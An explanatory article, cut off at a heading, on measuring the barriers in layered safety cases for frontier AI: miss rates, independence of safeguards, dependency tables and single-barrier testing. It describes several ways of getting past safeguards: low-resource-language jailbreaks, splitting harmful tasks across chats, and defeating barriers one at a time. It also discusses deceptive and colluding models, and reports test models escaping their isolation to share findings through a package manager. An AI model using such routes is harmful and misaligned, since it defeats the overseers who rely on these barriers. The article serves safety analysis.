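# Measuring each barrier in a layered safety case for frontier AI

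## What a layered safety case claims

A safety case is a document in which the people responsible for a system argue, step by step and from evidence, that it is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have written safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft and chemical works for decades. Since about 2024, companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, have started writing them too. For models that could do serious damage, the argument tends to rely on layers of safeguards. The developer concedes that every safeguard sometimes fails, but argues that harm is still unlikely because several would have to fail at once. Whether that conclusion holds depends on how often each safeguard fails and how often they fail together.

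### Who writes a safety case and who reads it

The developer writes the safety case. A reviewer, inside or outside the company, then looks for flaws in it, and a decision-maker such as the board or a regulator uses the result to decide whether to go ahead, most often with releasing the system. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide the document into four parts. The objectives state what "safe enough" means. The arguments explain why the system meets the objectives, the evidence supports the arguments, and the scope sets the conditions under which the case holds, such as who has access to the model and which safeguards are running. In their illustrative sketch, the objective is to keep the annual chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below one in ten million. The system counts as unsafe until the argument is persuasive, so a list of the tests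 a developer ran is not a safety case without an explanation of why the results imply that the system meets the objective.

A safety case can also inform decisions other than release, such as whether to continue training. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, call for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) continues. They describe full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledge how hard it is to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Senior company leaders read the documentation, and each can veto the run, according to 卜's Chinese news report on the guidelines, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*.

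Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). In energy, petrochemicals and transport, companies had traditionally shown that a system was safe by following set design rules. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that such rules gave companies little reason to think through the safety of their own systems as a whole. A safety case requires the developer to do that work. Safety cases have since spread to defense, aerospace, software and self-driving cars. However, Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that they work, even if most practitioners think they do, and some critics argue that they give false assurance.

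Feakins and colleagues object that safety cases in the AI literature mostly rely on tests of a finished model, whereas a traditional safety case begins with the design and continues until the system goes out of service. They point out that aircraft are fit to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, with testing as one step among many. This objection matters particularly for layered arguments. If one team built two safeguards from the same data, there is reason to expect them to fail together, but a reviewer who sees only final test scores would not know how they were built.

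### Defense in depth and the usual barriers

The simplest AI safety case claims that the model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without safeguards. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) calls this an inability argument. That argument is becoming harder to make for the strongest models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in making biological weapons. A developer in that position has to argue that measures around the model would stop the harm (a control argument), or that the model would behave well even though it could cause harm (a trustworthiness argument). Layered cases usually combine the two.

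A barrier is one safeguard that could by itself stop a given harm. The stack is the set of barriers as assembled and run together. Defense in depth means relying on several barriers, so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. The principle is standard in nuclear power, where operators want reliable normal operation but also surveillance and emergency plans in case that fails. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, explain it with the Swiss cheese model from accident research, in which each barrier is a slice with holes and an accident normally happens only when the holes line up.

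Bengio and colleagues recommend "layers of independent safeguards" and compare them to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, none of which works every time. OpenAI's published safety principles, *How we think about safety and alignment*, cite aerospace and nuclear power as models and say that the company layers defenses so that all of them would need to fail before an incident. The company's newer account from November 2026, *Managing frontier AI risk*, uses the heading "Defense in depth across the model lifecycle."

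A reader can easily take the word "independent" in the first of these statements for granted because it is part of the definition, but independence is the hardest thing a layered safety case has to show. OpenAI comes close to the same assumption when it writes in its principles that each safeguard has "unique strengths and gaps". It says it tests components individually and end-to-end, but does not mention checking whether they fail on the same cases.

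The stack of defenses against misuse, where a person seeks harmful help from the model, typically has four layers. An input classifier, usually a separate and smaller model, screens the request before the main model answers. If the request passes, the main model may still decline it because of refusal training, which teaches it to turn down harmful requests. If the model does answer, an output classifier screens the text before it reaches the user. Account monitoring looks at what one user does over many conversations and can lead to a ban. Developers include it partly because some users split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces. Bengio and colleagues give the example of two separate chats about a car's ignition that together explain how to hot-wire the car, and they note that this kind of misuse is hard to detect.

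These barriers are less separate than they appear in the list. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse more readily when the company has flagged the user as potentially high risk. This strengthens refusal training, but part of that strength now depends on the flagging, because a high-risk user who isn't flagged faces the ordinary refusal boundary.

Developers also use other safeguards. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey from an AI governance research center, covers training data filtering, access control and pre-release evaluations alongside post-training and monitoring. Developers use evaluations to learn whether barriers are necessary and how good they are, but an evaluation does not stop misuse by itself.

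A second group of barriers deals with the model's own conduct, for instance an AI agent that breaks into a computer system nobody asked it to touch. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) names three:

- Alignment training makes harmful or unauthorized actions less likely in the first place.
- Containment limits what the model can reach, for example by running its code in a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) without access to the internet.
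- Monitoring detects worrying behavior so that people can respond.

In OpenAI's monitoring, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff are supposed to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. So monitoring works as a barrier only against harms that take longer than the response.

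### The multiplication rule

A barrier's miss rate is the share of harmful cases in a stated set that it lets through. The joint miss rate of several barriers is the share that all of them let through. Suppose a developer tests three barriers on the same 1,000 harmful requests, and each barrier on its own misses 100, a miss rate of 10%.

Barriers fail independently when one barrier's failure on a case makes another's no more or less likely, so their miss rates multiply. If three barriers each miss 100 of 1,000 requests and fail independently, the first lets 100 through, the second misses ten of those, and the third misses one of those ten. The joint miss rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. If instead all three miss the same 100 requests, the second and third add nothing and the joint miss rate is one in ten, even though each barrier's individual score is the same as before.

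In general, for three barriers,

joint miss rate = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed) × P(third misses, given that both missed).

The multiplication rule replaces the two conditional probabilities with the plain miss rates, which is justified only if the barriers miss independently. Without independence, the individual miss rates only set limits on the joint miss rate. It cannot exceed the lowest individual rate, here one in ten, and it could be zero if no request got past all three barriers.

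Dung and Mai give a more extreme example. Ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1 all fail together with probability 0.0000000001 if their failures are independent, and with probability 0.1, a billion times higher, if their failures are perfectly correlated. A single technique with a failure probability of 0.01 would be a tenth as likely to fail as the ten perfectly correlated techniques.

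Real stacks presumably fall somewhere in between, and a small overlap is enough to make multiplication underestimate the joint miss rate. In the earlier example of three one-in-ten barriers, each barrier would still miss one in ten overall if one request in a hundred used a trick that beats all three and, on the other 99, the barriers failed independently, each about one time in eleven. But the joint miss rate would be about 1.07 percent, nearly eleven times what multiplication predicts. A fourth barrier with the same blind spot would lower it only to 1.01 percent, whereas multiplication predicts a tenfold reduction.

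A common cause is a single fault, condition or adversary that makes several barriers fail together. The language of a request could plausibly be one. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have got past models' refusals with requests in Swahili and other languages that are scarce in training data, although many current models resist this. If a developer also trained its classifiers mostly on English text, translating a request might get it past every barrier. Engineers can design against common causes. OpenAI describes network controls that it built so that compromising one workload or supporting service does not by itself open a path to the internet.

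### Which cases, and who chooses them

A miss rate holds only for a stated set of cases, so it matters who picks them. Testing a barrier with a fixed list of harmful requests measures only how it handles that list. An adaptive tester knows the defense and changes approach in response to it, which is closer to what a determined attacker does. There are many approaches to try. Bengio and colleagues report that one crowd-sourcing effort collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

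A low joint miss rate gives much less protection against someone who keeps trying. If the rate is one in a thousand, someone who tries 1,000 unrelated variants of a request has about a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through. An attacker who can tell which barrier stopped each attempt may do far better. If the attacker can beat the barriers separately and then combine the tricks, as a thief might open a combination lock one wheel at a time, about ten tries per barrier would be enough, or thirty in all. This can happen even if the three barriers are perfectly independent on a random list of requests. Account monitoring helps because it can stop the attempts early.

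The easy way to lower a miss rate is to block more requests, but this also increases false refusals, which are harmless requests that the system blocks or refuses. False refusals accumulate across layers. If each of three barriers wrongly stops one harmless request in a hundred, and they err independently, the stack stops almost three in a hundred. A miss rate means little without the false refusal rate at the same setting, because a classifier that blocks everything has a miss rate of zero.

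### Why one figure for the whole stack is not enough

An end-to-end test runs the whole stack and records only whether harm got through, not how each barrier performed. It estimates the joint miss rate for the cases in the test, which is the figure that matters for some purposes. But very different stacks can have the same joint miss rate. In each of the three invented stacks below, one harmful case in a thousand gets through.

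| Stack | Miss rate of each barrier | How the barriers fail | End-to-end result | Result if an attacker defeats the first barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10%, 10%, 10% | Independently | 0.1% | 1% |
| B | 0.1%, 100%, 100% | Only the first ever stops anything | 0.1% | 100% |
| C | 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.1% | All on the same cases | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Stack B relies on a single barrier because the other two add almost nothing, so one new attack could defeat it entirely. Stack C survives the loss of any one barrier, but the technique behind its misses already beats all three. A reviewer can't tell from the 0.1 percent figure which of these stacks the developer has built. To find out, a tester has to run every barrier on the same cases and record each verdict separately, even for barriers that a request would never have reached because an earlier one blocked it. Comparing individual and end-to-end results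 also helps if they come from the same cases. If the individual miss rates multiply to one in a thousand but the end-to-end test finds eleven misses in a thousand, the barriers share a weakness.

A trustworthy joint miss rate is only one input to residual risk, the risk that remains with all barriers in place. Residual risk also depends on how many harmful attempts there are, how likely a successful attempt is to cause real harm, and how bad that harm would be. With 5,000 serious attempts a year, a joint miss rate of one in a thousand lets about five through, while a rate of one in ten lets about 500 through.

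The objective in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues shows how demanding this can be. Suppose there is one attempt a year, and it would kill a thousand people unless the stack stopped it. To keep the yearly chance of those deaths below one in ten million, a developer would need eight independent barriers that each miss only one attempt in ten. If the barriers share a blind spot for one attempt in a hundred, the yearly chance stays at one in a hundred or higher, however many barriers the developer adds.

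## Deciding which safeguards count as separate barriers

Someone has to decide which safeguards count as separate barriers before anyone can measure miss rates. A developer may list five safeguards but have only two or three barriers, because some of the safeguards stop working whenever another one does. Engineers at chemical plants and fuel depots have strict rules for deciding what counts. These rules apply reasonably well to AI, except where they depend on accidents not adapting to the defenses.

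### From one harm to a list of candidates

Identifying separate barriers starts with defining one specific harm, such as a person without training in biology getting enough help from the developer's chat product to make a pathogen they could not otherwise have made. This definition specifies the attacker, the channel and the outcome, so a reviewer can tell whether a given safeguard would make any difference. "Misuse" would be too broad, because different safeguards stop different kinds of misuse.

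The next step is to set the system boundary, which separates the parts of the world that the developer answers for from their surroundings. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) describes two ways to get it wrong. If the boundary is too small, the argument leaves out some risks. If it is too big, the developer has to address risks outside its control. In the pathogen example, the boundary would include the model, the classifiers, the account system and the staff who read alerts, but not the user's laboratory. A misuse case also has to address adversarial use, which Long says safety engineers usually set aside to argue about intended use.

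The developer then traces the path to harm. Someone opens an account and sends a request, the model writes an answer, the answer reaches the screen, and the person, perhaps after many such exchanges, tries out what the model described. Anything that could interrupt one of these steps is a candidate barrier. A different path needs its own list, because someone who steals the model's weights and runs them elsewhere, for example, bypasses the classifiers and the account monitoring.

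Analysts can easily miss a path to an unacceptable outcome. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, British guidance that followed the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot, cites a review of earlier risk analyses in which analysts had missed some of the events that could start an overflow. They may therefore have underestimated how often the protection would have to work. Clymer and colleagues suggest examining an AI system twice, first for any subsystem that could cause the unacceptable outcome alone, and then for subsystems that could cause it by interacting.

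### The test for crediting a barrier

The process industries use layer of protection analysis to decide which safeguards to count. According to *Overview of Conditional Modifiers*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), the method combines estimates of how often a cause occurs, how likely each independent protection layer is to fail, and how bad the consequence would be. It became popular after AIChE published a book on it in 2001. An initiating event, such as a stuck gauge, starts the sequence, and the analyst counts only the layers that pass a test.

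The British fuel storage guidance requires every layer to be effective, independent and auditable. The Petro Solutions, a trade website, also lists specificity and puts figures on dependability. Together they give these criteria:

- **Specific.** The layer exists to prevent or limit one particular hazardous event.
- **Effective.** It can detect the danger, determine what to do and act in time, without help from another layer.
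- **Independent.** Neither the initiating event nor the failure of another credited layer disables it.
- **Dependable.** It cuts the risk at least tenfold and is available at least 90 percent of the time.
- **Auditable.** Someone can check, repeatedly, that it still works as designed.

A safeguard must be effective to count as a layer. Under the British guidance, a high-level alarm on a fuel tank does not qualify, even if it has its own sensor, because an alarm doesn't stop the fuel. It only improves another layer unless it is combined with a way to decide what to do and a way to shut off the flow. Primatech, a process safety consultancy, adds that a layer must still respond in time when other layers have failed.

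Under the strict version of the independence rule, an analyst can't claim a proposed layer separately if it shares a sensor, a valve or a human operator with another layer or with the initiating event. Nuclear sites apply similar rules. The US Department of Energy (DOE, 2015) allows credit for a plant's ordinary control system as one layer only, no matter how many safety loops are involved. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Instrumented Systems Used in Safety Significant and Hazardous Processes Design Guidance* (LANL, 2014) defines credited layers so that the failure of one will not cause the failure of another. For nuclear power plants, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) guide *Design of Instrumentation and Control Systems for Nuclear Power Plants* also covers defense in depth within the control equipment itself, as protection against common cause failure.

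The conference paper *Auditing IPLs Using Safety Critical Functions Manuals* reports that analysts typically leave auditability out of the analysis, and that often nobody thinks about it until someone has to do the audit. This omission would be particularly bad in AI, where a developer can change a barrier's performance in an afternoon by retraining a classifier or moving its threshold.

### A misuse stack under the same test

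Refusal training can count as a separate barrier, depending on how the analyst defines the initiating event. If the event is a user sending a harmful request, refusal training is a candidate barrier. If it is the model writing a harmful answer, refusal training has already failed, and its miss rate is already included in the event's frequency. A developer who starts from the number of harmful answers and then multiplies by the refusal miss rate counts the same barrier twice. Fuel depots have an equivalent problem when the control system that fills a tank is also supposed to stop it overflowing. Under the conservative approach in the British guidance, analysts give that system no credit as protection if its own failure could start the overflow.

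An input classifier is effective if its verdict blocks the request. If it only logs a flag, it is part of whichever barrier acts on that flag.

**An output classifier** has to meet the same condition, and it also has to act in time. Some products show an answer while the model is still writing it, so the classifier can detect a dangerous paragraph too late to stop the user from seeing it.

Account monitoring counts as a barrier only against harms that take several sessions, since a ban comes too late if the first answer was enough. To count as a separate barrier, it must also find misuse without relying on the classifiers. If the monitoring staff see only conversations that the classifiers flagged, they also miss any request that gets past the classifiers, so the monitoring is part of the classifier barrier.

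Access control, such as an identity check before someone can use the most capable model, is a complete barrier against people who can't pass the check, but it does nothing against someone who passes it honestly or has stolen an account. How much credit it gets in the safety case therefore depends on which attacker the stated harm involves.

**Training data filtering** removes dangerous material from what the model learns. It doesn't detect or block anything when a request arrives, so it fits the test badly. The closest match at a fuel depot is a tank with an overflow arrangement that keeps a vapor cloud from forming. The British guidance puts such tanks outside the scope of the analysis because that hazard is no longer there. Filtering therefore seems to belong in the estimate of what the model could do if every barrier failed. A developer who lowers that estimate because of filtering shouldn't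 also count filtering as a barrier.

Independence from the initiating event is the hardest criterion to carry over to AI. A gauge doesn't stick because the alarm is broken, but a person who knows that a classifier will screen a request can word it to get past the classifier. No barrier that reads an adaptive attacker's text is therefore strictly independent of the initiating event. The developer can still credit such a barrier, but only against a stated kind of attacker and with test results from people who attacked in the same way.

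### Building a dependency table

A dependency table lists the candidate barriers in rows and the things they might share in columns. An analyst fills in each cell with a specific name, such as that of a dataset or settings file, because vague entries like "safety data" hide overlaps. Here is a table for an invented developer.

| Barrier | Base model | Training data | What it reads | Configuration | Operators | Relies on the main model not being deceptive? |
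|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Main model | Attack set A | The request | Model release settings | Model team | Yes |
| Input classifier | Small model S | Attack set A | The request | Safeguards file | Safeguards team | No |
| Output classifier | Small model S | Attack set A, with answers | The answer | Safeguards file | Safeguards team | Partly, because the model could disguise an answer |
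| Account monitoring | Main model, reading logs | Past bans | Conversations that the classifiers flagged | Safeguards file | Safeguards team | Yes |

The columns show where the barriers overlap. Three of the four barriers were trained on attack set A, so none of those three has been trained on kinds of attack that the set lacks. One bad edit to the safeguards file could disable three barriers. The main model is both the system being guarded and the reader of the logs. The column for what each barrier reads shows that account monitoring depends directly on the classifiers.

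The last column matters most for harms that the model itself might cause. If a developer relies on alignment training and also has a copy of the same model watch for bad behavior, both barriers depend on the assumption that the model isn't deceptive. A deceptive model here means one that behaves well under observation while pursuing other aims.

Each row has to include everything the barrier needs to work. Dowell (2018), in *Understanding IPL Boundaries*, warns that engineers who draw a protection layer's boundary too narrowly may fail to test or maintain the equipment and human actions they left out. Los Alamos counts electrical power, instrument air, ventilation and communication links as part of a safety system if the system needs them to work. For a classifier, the equivalents are the software that routes text to it, the file that holds its threshold, and whoever has permission to switch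 it off. If the routing software passes requests through unchecked when the classifier is overloaded, heavy traffic removes the barrier. The Los Alamos guidance recommends designing systems so that their most likely failures leave the process in a safe state, which here would mean holding the request back.

A table with no shared entries doesn't prove that the safeguards are independent. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2003) requires designers of process plants to assess the layers' diversity and physical separation, as well as common causes of failure. Its standard, which it has since revised, gives the example of whether plugged relief valves could cause the same problems as plugged sensors. A relief valve and a sensor share no parts, but the same dirty fluid can plug both. Similarly, an unusually encoded request could get past two classifiers, even if different teams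 built them from different data.

### When two barriers share an item

The simplest response is to merge them and claim one barrier. Suppose the input and output classifiers each miss 10 percent of harmful cases. Merged, they count as one barrier that misses 10 percent, rather than the 1 percent that multiplying would give. The 10 percent figure is safe to claim on the tested cases even if the two classifiers always fail together. The developer keeps running both but doesn't claim the extra protection. Merging is also the only honest choice when one barrier works on the other's output, as with the account monitoring above.

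Another option is to redesign one of the safeguards so that they no longer share the item. Some columns take much more work than others. Splitting the safeguards file in two, with different people allowed to edit each half, might take a week, as might sending the monitoring staff a random sample of conversations that no classifier flagged. Building the output classifier on a different base model, with different training data, is a much bigger job, and the two classifiers might still share blind spots if both base models learned from similar text.

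The developer can also keep both barriers as they are and measure the dependence between them. Process engineers are familiar with partial dependence. *Evaluating Protection Layers That Are Not Independent* (2008) describes "almost" independent layers, which have separate components but share a supply of plant air, electricity or cooling water. For partly dependent layers, *Dependent, independent, and pseudo-independent protection layers in risk analysis* says that assuming independence may be too optimistic and that giving no credit is pessimistic. As a middle course, the British guidance lets the analyst show "sufficient" independence through a detailed study of how each element can fail. When a layer shares components with the control system whose failure started the event, the guidance caps the layer's credit at a tenfold reduction.

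The guidance illustrates this with a tank operator. If the automatic gauge fails, the analyst may still credit the operator with responding to a separate high-level alarm. If the operator failed to stop the filling, the analyst may have to assume that the operator will also miss the alarm. The same reasoning applies to a reviewer on an AI company's safeguards team who handles two kinds of alert. If the first alert never reached the reviewer, the second still has a fair chance of working. If the reviewer saw the first alert and judged it harmless, a second alert about the same user adds much less protection.

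Plant engineers often have to estimate dependence between barriers from sparse failure records, for instance with a beta factor, the fraction of a component's failures that come from a shared cause. AI developers can measure dependence by running thousands of requests through two classifiers and counting how many get past both. Measuring is therefore usually the best option for barriers that share training data or a base model. It works less well for barriers that share staff or settings, because failures from those causes are rare and don't show up in a batch of test prompts.

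### Seven alignment techniques and seven ways to fail

The most systematic attempt so far to find shared failures among alignment techniques is the October 2025 paper by Dung and Mai. They took seven techniques for making a model behave well and asked which of seven conditions could plausibly defeat each one:

- Developers are unwilling or unable to pay what the safe method costs, in money or performance.
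- Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- Models start pretending to be aligned early in training.
- AI systems collude with each other.
- Narrow training, for example on writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave broadly (emergent misalignment).
- Checking a piece of work is not much easier than producing it.
- Good behavior in training does not carry over to new situations.

"Yes" in the table below means Dung and Mai judged the technique vulnerable. Three cells show both verdicts because Dung and Mai's table differs from their text.

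| Technique | Cost | Capability jumps | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard checking | Poor carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback (people rate outputs) | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback (a model rates outputs) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong (a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
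| Debate (two AIs argue before a human judge) | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering (editing internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty) | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI (a system that explains and predicts but has no goals) | Yes | Unclear (text: yes) | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification (a person splits tasks up for weaker AIs, then trains on the results) | Yes | No | No (text: possibly) | No (text: possibly) | No | No | Yes |

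Dung and Mai filled in each cell by reasoning from how the technique works, with support from the literature where they found some. They argue that human feedback fails at very high capability because people can't reward true statements if they can't tell which statements are true. Collusion between AIs can't corrupt human feedback, because the ratings come from humans. Some cells rest on analogy, such as the one for AI feedback and emergent misalignment. Researchers first showed emergent misalignment mainly in OpenAI models, and it isn't public whether OpenAI trained those models with AI feedback. Dung and Mai still mark AI feedback as vulnerable, since it changes a model in much the same way as human feedback does.

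The three techniques at the top of the table fit most easily into the way companies already train models, but they share five weaknesses. Two of them, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training, have identical rows. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better. In every column except the last, at least one of them holds up, although Dung and Mai note that nobody had demonstrated debate in a state-of-the-art general system. Six of the seven techniques fail when training carries over poorly.

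Dung and Mai call their analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain", and a safety case can't use it as a measurement. A "yes" in their table means a non-negligible chance of failure under the stated condition. The table doesn't give the size of that chance or the likelihood of the condition, so nobody can use it to calculate a joint miss rate. They also left out monitoring and other safeguards around the model, which might well fail in different ways. The paper is most useful for showing a developer where to look for shared failures. If a developer applies several of these techniques to one model, the strict rule from the process industries would count them as one barrier anyway, since they all act through the same weights.

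Dung told Foom, an online magazine, that there "has not been much systematic thinking" about what defense in depth means for AI. Correlations between barriers matter even against an intelligent adversary, though a reader of the article objected that they don't, because such an adversary can make normally unrelated failures happen at the same time. The objection is partly right, as the earlier comparison with a combination lock showed. But an attacker needs only one trick to get past barriers that share a weakness, and several if the weaknesses differ. Finding and combining several tricks takes longer and gives the developer more chances to notice.

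### When another barrier is a poor use of effort

OscarD (2025), in *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, argues that adding more real barriers isn't always better when money and staff are limited. A capable attacker may get through any number of weak layers with little extra effort. In his example, no quantity of consumer-grade firewalls and antivirus software will keep out a state's hackers, and one highly secure layer would protect better. Extra layers also make the system more complicated, which creates new interactions for attackers to exploit and makes a mistake in the safety case more likely.

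Suppose a classifier misses 10 percent of harmful cases, and the team has time either to improve it until it misses 2 percent or to build a second one. Building the second is better only if it misses fewer than one in five of the cases that get past the first. If its errors are independent of the first one's and it misses 10 percent, the pair misses 1 percent. If it misses half of the cases that get past the first, the pair misses 5 percent, and the team should have improved the first classifier instead. A second classifier would probably also add false refusals.

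In the comments, zeshen replied that safety engineers don't treat this as a choice between many weak barriers and one strong one. They want more than one because even a barrier that seems excellent is often not 100 percent effective. OscarD answered that the budget forces the choice anyway. He is right about that, but his own post contains a better argument for using several barriers, which is that people are bad at proving that real systems are safe. The 2 percent figure for the improved classifier could be wrong for a reason nobody has thought of. With a single barrier, the final risk estimate would be wrong by the same factor, while a second, different barrier would limit the damage. So it makes sense to strengthen the best barrier first, but only until doubts about its measured miss rate matter more than the miss rate itself.

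### Where the system ends

The boundary in the pathogen example was easy to draw because the harm starts with a person's request and passes through the developer's servers. Long doubts that safety engineering transfers so smoothly to highly capable AI. In Long's view, anyone who applies its methods to such a system immediately runs into the unsolved scientific problems of agent foundations, the theory of what agents are and how they reason. If that is right, the difficulty begins with drawing the boundary, before anyone has listed a barrier. It is harder to say what the system includes when an AI agent writes its own tools and leaves notes that later runs use than when the safety case is about a pump.

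*Agent-Boundary Uncertainty* (Autio, 2026) discusses an incident in which OpenAI models under test got around their isolation from the internet and used an internal package manager as a message board, so that supposedly independent runs pooled their discoveries. Autio asks whether the agent was the model's weights, one running copy, the copy together with its memory and tools, or the whole communicating cluster. The developer would have different things to fix depending on the answer. For example, a boundary around a single running copy would have left out the message board.

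Autio also gives what is probably the best reply to Long. He argues that the first safety question is whether the model's boundary is the causal boundary that matters for evaluation and intervention, rather than what the true agent is. This suits safety cases, which Buhl and colleagues tie to a given operational context. Without needing a theory of agency, a developer can start from the harm and include everything through which the model could cause it, such as shared storage, stored passwords and package managers.

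For misuse of a chat product, this reply seems good enough. It is weaker for agents that can find routes nobody listed, and probably no one at OpenAI had listed the package manager as a way for models to communicate with each other. For such systems, the developer needs evidence that the boundary is drawn correctly, for instance from testers who look for unlisted routes. Each time they find one, the developer has to redraw the boundary and check again which barriers still stand between the model and the harm.

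## Testing one barrier on its own

Once a developer has a list of separate barriers, it needs to find the miss rate of each one. A single-barrier test measures how often one barrier fails to stop harmful cases with no other barrier active. In a working product, one barrier may stop cases that another misses, so the developer has to turn off the other barriers before testing one.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from February 2025, recommend five steps:

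1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which threat actors they must hold off, and under what assumptions.
2. List the planned safeguards. System safeguards stop people with access to the model from getting harmful behavior out of it, access safeguards keep threat actors away from it, and maintenance safeguards keep the rest effective over time.
3. Collect evidence that the safeguards are good enough, for instance from red-teaming, in which people attack the system to find its weaknesses.
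4. Plan regular reassessments, because new attacks appear after release.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and write down why.

Single-barrier tests belong to the third step. The institute accepts evidence from red-teaming, either of all the safeguards together or of individual components, and from existing datasets and automated attacks. It wants third parties to gather the evidence or at least assess it. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* also supports testing components separately, because evaluating everything at once is often too difficult.

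The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says in a report on safeguards for frontier models that its members test safeguards both individually and in combination. Individual tests locate weaknesses earlier and more precisely, while combined tests can reveal problems between components that work correctly alone. For a single safeguard, developers may measure how many harmful cases a classifier catches, or how well refusals hold up when the wording of a prompt changes. They may also have AI models write varied test cases to find gaps.

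The Forum lists several kinds of testers for combined tests, most of whom could also test a single barrier. Internal teams know how the model works but may share the company's blind spots. Outside red-teaming firms bring experience from other companies' models. Developers can also give selected researchers special access, or pay a bounty to anyone who finds a weakness. The Forum sets no pass mark or minimum number of test cases, so a developer has to justify the pass mark and number it chooses.

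### The procedure

The developer first writes down a claim that the test could refute. In the pathogen example, the claim might be that the output classifier misses fewer than 5 percent of answers that would really help a novice, while blocking at most 0.5 percent of harmless answers. The claim also needs a definition of "novice". *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines a novice as a person with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. A claim about a state laboratory would need a different test.

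Next, the developer removes the other barriers from the test. Suppose a tester sends 1,000 harmful requests to the complete product. Refusal training stops 950, and the output classifier stops 40 of the 50 harmful answers that remain. The product has blocked 99 percent of the requests, but the classifier missed one in five of the harmful answers it checked. Those 50 answers are also an unrepresentative sample, because they all came from requests that got past refusal training. To test the classifier on all 1,000 requests, the developer runs it on the output of a model that does not refuse.

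Developers have such models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions a "helpful-only" version that exists during training and has no safeguards. Fable and Mythos are one model with two sets of safeguards, stricter for the general public and looser for vetted users. Anthropic kept this arrangement for its November release, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

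However, swapping the model can change the barrier. Some classifiers are probes, which use the main model's internal activity instead of its text, and the Forum notes that probes generally need retraining for each new model version. A probe's score with a helpful-only model may therefore not hold for the released one. For barriers that screen requests, the developer can avoid this problem by keeping the released model and recording each barrier's decision without enforcing it. This doesn't work for barriers that screen answers, because the released model refuses most harmful requests and so produces few harmful answers to screen. For these barriers, the developer needs to test with a helpful-only model as close as possible to the released one, and also check the barrier on any harmful answers testers get from the released model.

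The test needs both harmful and harmless cases. In Clymer and colleagues' procedure, specialists in the threat write a representative set of harmful requests. The harmless set should include ordinary traffic and requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a nurse's questions about an infection. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that developers report results for each category of biological risk, along with false positives on harmless prompts.

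The test cases should not come from the barrier's training data. They also should not be collected with the barrier's help, which can easily happen by accident. Anthropic drew some test conversations about finding software vulnerabilities from traffic picked up by its monitoring probes, and the first stage of its cyber classifier is also a probe. If the two kinds of probe have similar blind spots, the sample was less likely to include conversations that the classifier would miss.

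The developer then decides what the testers know and how long they have. According to the Forum, many developers give testers at least the resources they expect real adversaries to have, sometimes including the model's weights or higher usage limits. Clymer and colleagues would hire people with a record of getting past safeguards, pay them large sums for succeeding and make sure they own no shares in the company. They would also train the safeguards on the testers' queries only through the routine patching that runs in the real product, because further training could make the safeguards good at stopping this team in particular.

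Whether the tester adapts can matter more than anything else in the setup. SC Media, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 blocked 100 percent of offensive cyber tasks when nobody tried to evade them. An automated attacker that could change its approach over up to 400 turns succeeded 5.4 percent of the time. These figures are for all the safeguards together, but a single barrier can show the same kind of gap.

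The developer should define a miss before seeing any results. Clymer and colleagues grade each answer from 0, not helpful at all, to 1, as helpful as an answer from the model without safeguards, so someone has to choose the grade at which an answer counts as harmful. Anthropic's classifiers often hand a flagged request to a weaker model instead of refusing it, which counts as a stop only if the weaker model can't provide the dangerous help either. An escalation to a human is neither a stop nor a miss until the human has decided. If an AI model does the grading, people should check a sample of its grades, since a grader built on the same base model as the classifier may fail to detect the same harmful answers.

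Testers should report the miss rate and the false refusal rate at the same setting, with the number of cases behind each. They should also report the barrier's version, the categories of harm tested, and the time and resources they had, because others need these details to repeat the test or tell when it has gone out of date.

### Refusal training, account bans and human reviewers

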